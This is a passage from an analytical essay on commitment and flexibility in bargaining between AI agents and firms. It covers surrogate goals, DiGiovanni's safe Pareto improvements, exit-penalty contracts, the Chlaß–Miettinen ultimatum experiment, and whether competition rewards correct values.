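Both conditions restrain agents that would choose tougher demands, but neither stops selection from making already tough agents more common. A stubborn agent satisfies both conditions because it demands everything regardless of what it knows or who joins. In the calculation where the stubborn share rises from 25% to 50%, no agent ever raises its demand.

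A conditional refuser could deny the less damaging clash to anyone who demands everything. This would keep the original deterrent, but the refuser would again lose 3 in each fight. Once someone had demanded everything, both sides would also prefer to switch to the less damaging clash, so the refusal might not be renegotiation-proof.

### Setting demands after adopting a surrogate goal

DiGiovanni's case for adopting a surrogate goal before settling any demands becomes stronger if foreknowledge independence matters.

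Suppose an owner gives its delegate a surrogate goal, so that a clash leaves the owner with 0 but the delegate counts it as −3. If the delegate sets the demand, it values asking for 60% at 0.78, so it asks for half instead. If the owner sets the demand beforehand, knowing that the surrogate goal will come later, it values asking for 60% at 1.08, and the delegate inherits a demand it would not have chosen.

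The right order may not be enough if the owner keeps making other decisions that affect the bargaining. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda quotes Oesterheld on somebody who plans to hand their resources to an AI in 20 years. It would be a problem if they made many decisions differently in the meantime, such as how to train their AI systems, because they knew the AI would have a surrogate goal. Which decisions an owner would have to leave to the delegate is still an open question.

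### Commitments that rule out later improvements

An early commitment can also prevent an improvement. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs can each bind a successor to demanding 60% of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may bind their successors before either sees the other's commitment.

A promise to back down if the demands clashed might not solve this, because the other side could exploit it by demanding more, as in the Scheduling Game.

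A demand for 60% still leaves room for an improvement, since a renegotiation program can keep the demand and replace only the fight. The harm comes from also fixing what happens after a refusal, for example by ordering the successor to fight no matter what the other side proposes. An AI that felt it had to commit early could fix its demand and leave open how to resolve a clash. Its counterpart might still refuse to cooperate if it suspected that the AI had raised its demand because it expected a clash to do little damage.

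Early choices could have a lasting influence even if they don't bind anyone. Whether an AI wants to use these mechanisms may depend on its views about decision theory, and DiGiovanni notes that such views don't necessarily correct themselves. Developers or earlier AIs could pass on an attitude that makes later AIs turn down improvements they would otherwise have accepted.

It is unclear whether waiting to commit is safer. The proof for renegotiation programs assumes that players commit independently. If improvements are harder to arrange when one side moves first, an agent that waits and has to move second may miss out on them. DiGiovanni therefore worries that efforts to prevent rash commitments could also delay helpful ones.

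He thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special help, but that developers can't ignore the risk that they won't. The AIs might also adopt these improvements only after a conflict has begun. One of his aims is to produce a checklist of simple warning signs that AIs and their overseers could consult before committing. He concedes that a checklist might do little against a general race to commit.

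## What the freedom to revise is worth

An agent that commits early can't respond to what it learns afterwards. Suppose it would get 50 out of 100 by staying flexible and 60 by committing. With probability *s*, it later finds that the terms were a mistake, and being unable to change them reduces what it gets by 40. Committing then gets it 60 − 40*s* on average, which is better than staying flexible only if *s* is below 25%. On average, committing leaves the agent 6 better off if *s* is 10% and 6 worse off if *s* is 40%.

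The agent should commit only if the chance of a mistake is below the gain from committing divided by the loss from a mistake. If it would lose 200 from a mistake instead of 40, it should commit only if it is more than 95% sure of the terms.

### Firms that invest early

Competing firms face the same trade-off. A firm that builds a large factory before its rivals can expect them to produce less, but it is stuck with the factory if the market turns out badly. Spencer and Brander (1992) compared the two effects under uncertain demand in *Pre-commitment and flexibility*. According to Ruble's (2016) summary in *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty*, they found that the leading firm does better to commit as long as uncertainty isn't too large. Their result assumes linear demand.

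In Ruble's numerical example, the future price of capital is uncertain. A unit costs 0.5 now and is equally likely to cost more or less later. The table applies Ruble's formulas to a few cases, with profits in thousandths.

| Later price of capital | Wait | Buy everything now | Free to buy some now and more later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for certain | 27.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 28.9 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
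| 0.3 or 0.7 | 32.2 | 31.3 | 32.8 |

Waiting becomes more valuable as the price becomes less predictable, because the firm can expand when capital is cheap and hold back when it is expensive. Once the price can move by more than about 0.18 either way, waiting beats buying everything now. In the last row, the firm does best by buying 0.15 units now, instead of 0.25, and deciding on the rest later.

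The two sides may also differ in how much they value flexibility. In *Rivalry in Uncertain Export Markets*, Dewit and Leahy (2001) model two rival exporters and find that both commit when uncertainty is low and both wait when it is high. In between, the firm with lower costs commits and its rival waits.

However, more uncertainty can also make a firm invest sooner. *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2005) shows that this can happen when going first is an advantage and each firm also benefits from the other's investment. The leader then has to move early to avoid losing its place.

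### When both sides commit

The agent gets 60 by committing only if its counterpart will accept 40. Suppose one counterpart in ten has also committed to 60. A committed agent gets nothing with that counterpart, while a flexible one gets 40. Committing is then better than staying flexible only if *s* is below about 14%.

The economist Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of this problem in 1982. In the model, as Dutta (2011) describes it in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, both sides announce demands before they know how costly it will be to back down. Each side then learns its own cost but not the other's. The cost is either negligible or larger than the whole prize. Crawford found that if high costs are unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. In Dutta's simplified version, this holds whenever the chance of a high cost is below one half.

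*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) derives a race to commit like the one discussed earlier, but for commitments that cost a little to make. If attempts to commit never fail, one possible outcome is that one side commits and takes everything, while the other doesn't try because it would pay the cost and gain nothing. If attempts sometimes fail, the other side also has a reason to try, and the only outcome left is that both sides try and often clash.

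Dutta reaches a more hopeful conclusion by letting the chance of success depend on the demands. A greedy demand leaves the other side little to gain by conceding, so the other side is more likely to stand firm. This effect can remove disagreement altogether if the penalty for backing down can take any value over a wide range and both sides learn the penalties almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. It does so if high penalties are common enough, or if both sides face the same penalty.

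A public dispute can reveal how much each side would lose by backing down. Dutta gives the example of the dispute between the campaigner Anna Hazare and the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. Neither side could be sure beforehand whom the public would support. Rallies and polls then showed that Hazare had far more to lose by retreating, and the government backed down.

### Putting a price on backing down

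An agent can also make a commitment that it is able to break at a cost. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996), each bargainer claims a share and can later accept less at some cost. A bargainer's share rises with the marginal cost of backing down. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) studies a related model in which each bargainer makes one demand and then either stands firm or concedes. In the simplest version, each side pays a fixed amount for every unit it concedes.

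| First side's cost per unit conceded | Second side's cost per unit conceded | First side's share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33–67% |
| 3 | 1 | 60–80% |
| 10 | 10 | 48–52% |
| 30 | 10 | 73–76% |

I worked out these ranges from Dutta's formula.

An agent whose cost of backing down is three times its counterpart's gets roughly three quarters of the prize, even though either could still back down. If both sides raise their costs tenfold, neither gains much on average, but both find it harder to change course. Both sides know the costs in this model, so they make compatible demands and neither has to back down.

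A penalty for backing down that is high enough to keep a demand believable can be too high to safeguard against mistakes. Suppose the agent and the other side each insist on 60. Backing down gives the agent 40, and no deal gives it nothing. If the penalty is 30, the agent still gets 10 by backing down, so the other side can wait for it to surrender. The penalty has to be above 40 to prevent this. But the agent also loses 40 if it is stuck with mistaken terms, so it would never accept a penalty that high to escape them.

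The penalty is more useful against disasters. If a mistake would mean a loss of 200, a penalty of 50 is high enough to make the demand believable and low enough to be worth incurring. It limits the loss to 50, so committing is worthwhile if *s* is below 20%, compared with 5% if there were no way out.

### Contracts that either side can leave

Exit penalties work better when they protect a deal that both sides want. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) studied contracts between software agents that let either side leave by paying the other a fixed penalty.

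In their example, a contractor needs a worker to do a task. The contractor expects someone else to offer later to do it for between 0 and 100, with an average of 50. The worker expects a later offer of between 0 and 110 for the same work, with an average of 55. They can't agree on a binding contract, because the contractor won't pay more than 50 and the worker won't accept less than 55.

Now suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, with a penalty of 30 if the contractor leaves and 20 if the worker leaves. The worker has to decide first.

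1. The contractor leaves if it can get the task done for less than 22.5, since it then saves more than the penalty. The chance of this is 22.5%.
2. The worker would gain by leaving for any offer above 72.5 if the contractor were certain to stay. But if the worker stays and the contractor leaves, the worker is free to take the other offer and also collects 30. The worker therefore holds out for an offer above about 87.
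3. The contractor's expected cost falls from 50 to about 45.8, and the worker's expected income rises from 55 to about 61.7.

The worker's reluctance to leave first wastes some good outside offers, but both sides still gain. Sandholm and Lesser also prove that, under mild conditions, a contract with exit penalties can leave both sides better off than any fully binding contract. This holds, for example, if the worker's possible offers have an upper limit and the contractor has some chance of finding a price below the worker's average outside offer.

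This wasn't obvious, because being able to respond to information can hurt both sides in a game. Sandholm and Lesser illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which the players press buttons marked "cooperate" and "defect". Two self-interested players both defect and get a total of 2. Without the labels, they have to press at random, and their total averages 4.5.

The penalty of 30 works here because the contractor leaves in response to a cheap outside offer, which the worker can't create by being difficult. In the dispute over 60, the other side can make leaving attractive just by refusing to settle.

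### Releasing an agent when the facts change

An agent could instead commit to demanding 60 unless specified evidence shows that the terms are mistaken. Suppose it is bargaining over an oil field and will drop its demand if an independent survey finds much less oil than expected. The other side can't affect the survey by refusing to settle, so it gains nothing by waiting. A promise to drop the demand if the other side refuses would not be a commitment, because the other side loses nothing by refusing.

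Suppose *s* is 40%, the survey detects three quarters of mistakes, and the agent gets 50 when it is released. The agent then averages 53, compared with 44 if it can never be released and 50 if it never commits. But if the other side could fake a bad survey whenever it liked, the agent would always get 50, so it would gain nothing by committing. Agents that revise their priors have a similar weakness if rivals can stage the events that prompt a revision.

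The agent shouldn't control the evidence either. If it could declare the terms mistaken on its own, it would be tempted to do so whenever talks stalled, and the other side would wait for that declaration. Sandholm and Lesser raise the same problem with contracts that depend on events only one side can see. They add that people often can't list every relevant event in advance, and that a contract covering many combinations of events soon becomes unmanageable. Release on evidence therefore works best for a few large, foreseeable mistakes that an outsider can check.

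An expiry date is simpler, and neither side can fake it. But the other side can wait for it, so a short commitment works only if waiting hurts them. Massey (2014), in *Essays on the use of commitment and tough negotiation tactics in bargaining*, models commitments that last for one round. Pretending to be committed can still help, as in the reputational models described earlier. Massey also points out that if the other side can't tell a commitment from a bluff, the agent may as well bluff and keep its freedom. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, find that bargaining becomes a war of attrition when commitments wear off at random and agents can make new ones.

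Commitments can be shorter still if both sides have to approve them. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained software agents that propose their next actions and are bound only if everyone accepts the combined plan. The agents cooperated more and earned more than agents trained by several other methods. They can change course at the next step, but they can't use this kind of commitment to force a concession, because a counterpart can reject any plan it dislikes.

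### An experiment with binding minimums

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested how people use commitments they can't take back. In their experiment, 288 students in Jena, Germany, each played 16 rounds with a different partner every time. In each round, a proposer suggested how to divide €12. If the responder rejected the proposal, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing.

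Each student played one of three versions:

- In the standard ultimatum game, the responder chose a minimum acceptable offer that the proposer couldn't see.
- In the one-sided version, the responder announced a binding minimum before the proposer made an offer.
- In the two-sided version, both players announced binding minimums at the same time.

Purely self-interested proposers would take everything in the standard game. In the one-sided version, self-interested responders would demand €10, leaving the proposer with €2, the same amount a rejection would bring. The same should happen in the two-sided version, because a proposer can only lose by committing before seeing the responder's minimum.

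The students were much less greedy. Responders' commitments averaged about €6.45, and none of them demanded €10. In the two-sided version, proposers did commit, and by the end almost everybody demanded €5 or €6.

By the last rounds, responders earned an estimated €3.60 in the standard game and about €6 in the one-sided and two-sided versions. Proposers earned about €6 in all three. The responders' gain therefore came mostly from avoiding failed deals, not from taking money from proposers. Agreement was 21 percentage points more likely in the one-sided version than in the standard game, and 26 points more likely in the two-sided version. Almost no money went to waste in the late rounds of either version.

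Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities best explain these results. Another, simpler reason, at least in the one-sided version, may be that proposers could see the minimum and no longer had to guess what the responder would accept.

The experiment gives encouraging results about how commitment affects bargaining, but it doesn't measure what people lose by being unable to revise. The prize was always €12, and nobody learned anything after committing that would have made the terms a mistake.

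### Facts, tactics and values

Whether an agent can safely stay open to revision depends on what it might be wrong about. If it might be wrong about a fact, such as how much oil a field contains, independent evidence is often available, so the agent can commit to a demand and still allow that evidence to release it from the commitment.

Tactics are harder to leave open to revision, because the evidence about them usually comes from the opponent. An agent that drops a threat when it seems not to be working gives its opponent a reason to ignore the threat. The agent can more safely review its tactics between disputes, but an opponent it expects to meet again may still hold out to influence the review.

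Values are different, because no survey can show that an agent wants the wrong things, and a counterpart skilled at arguing could try to talk it out of its demand. But a change of values often gives the agent no reason to drop the demand. If it wanted money for paperclips and now wants it for hospitals, it still prefers 60 to 50. The agent is trapped only if its new values condemn the commitment itself, for example if it has promised to carry out a threat it now considers cruel.

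### Does competition reward correct values?

Mistakes about facts and tactics tend to make an agent lose resources, so competition gives agents a reason to correct them. Mistaken values, meaning values that the agent would give up after careful reflection, may not have this effect, because an agent devoted to a worthless goal can gather as much money as one devoted to a good goal.

In the original example, suppose *s* is 40%. Committing is then worth 44 and staying flexible 50, by the standards the agent would hold after reflection. How the agent fares in competition depends on how much of the loss of 40 is a loss of resources.

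| Part of the loss that is resources | Resources from committing | Resources from staying flexible | Which agents spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 44 | 50 | Flexible ones |
| Half | 52 | 50 | Committed ones |
| None | 60 | 50 | Committed ones |

In the last two rows, committed agents spread even though they would regret the commitment if they could reflect on it. The freedom to revise is valuable to them, but it doesn't help them compete.

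The selection models described earlier fit this picture because they count only material payoffs. Depending on the game, selection can favour mild altruism or mild spite, regardless of which is morally better.

Correct values might still help indirectly. Agents that can choose their partners may avoid those with repugnant goals, and agents that question their values might also tend to question their factual beliefs. But partners reward the values they like, which may not be correct, and an agent could be an excellent scientist without ever reconsidering what it wants. Reflection could also make an agent less competitive, for instance by leading it to give away resources that a rival would use to grow.

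Revisable values could survive without any such advantage, as long as they don't reduce what an agent gets from bargaining. If an agent can get 60 by binding only its demand, agents that also fix their values do no better in competition. But if counterparts doubt the demand of an agent that might change its mind, and concede only 58, agents with fixed values get 2 more from every deal.
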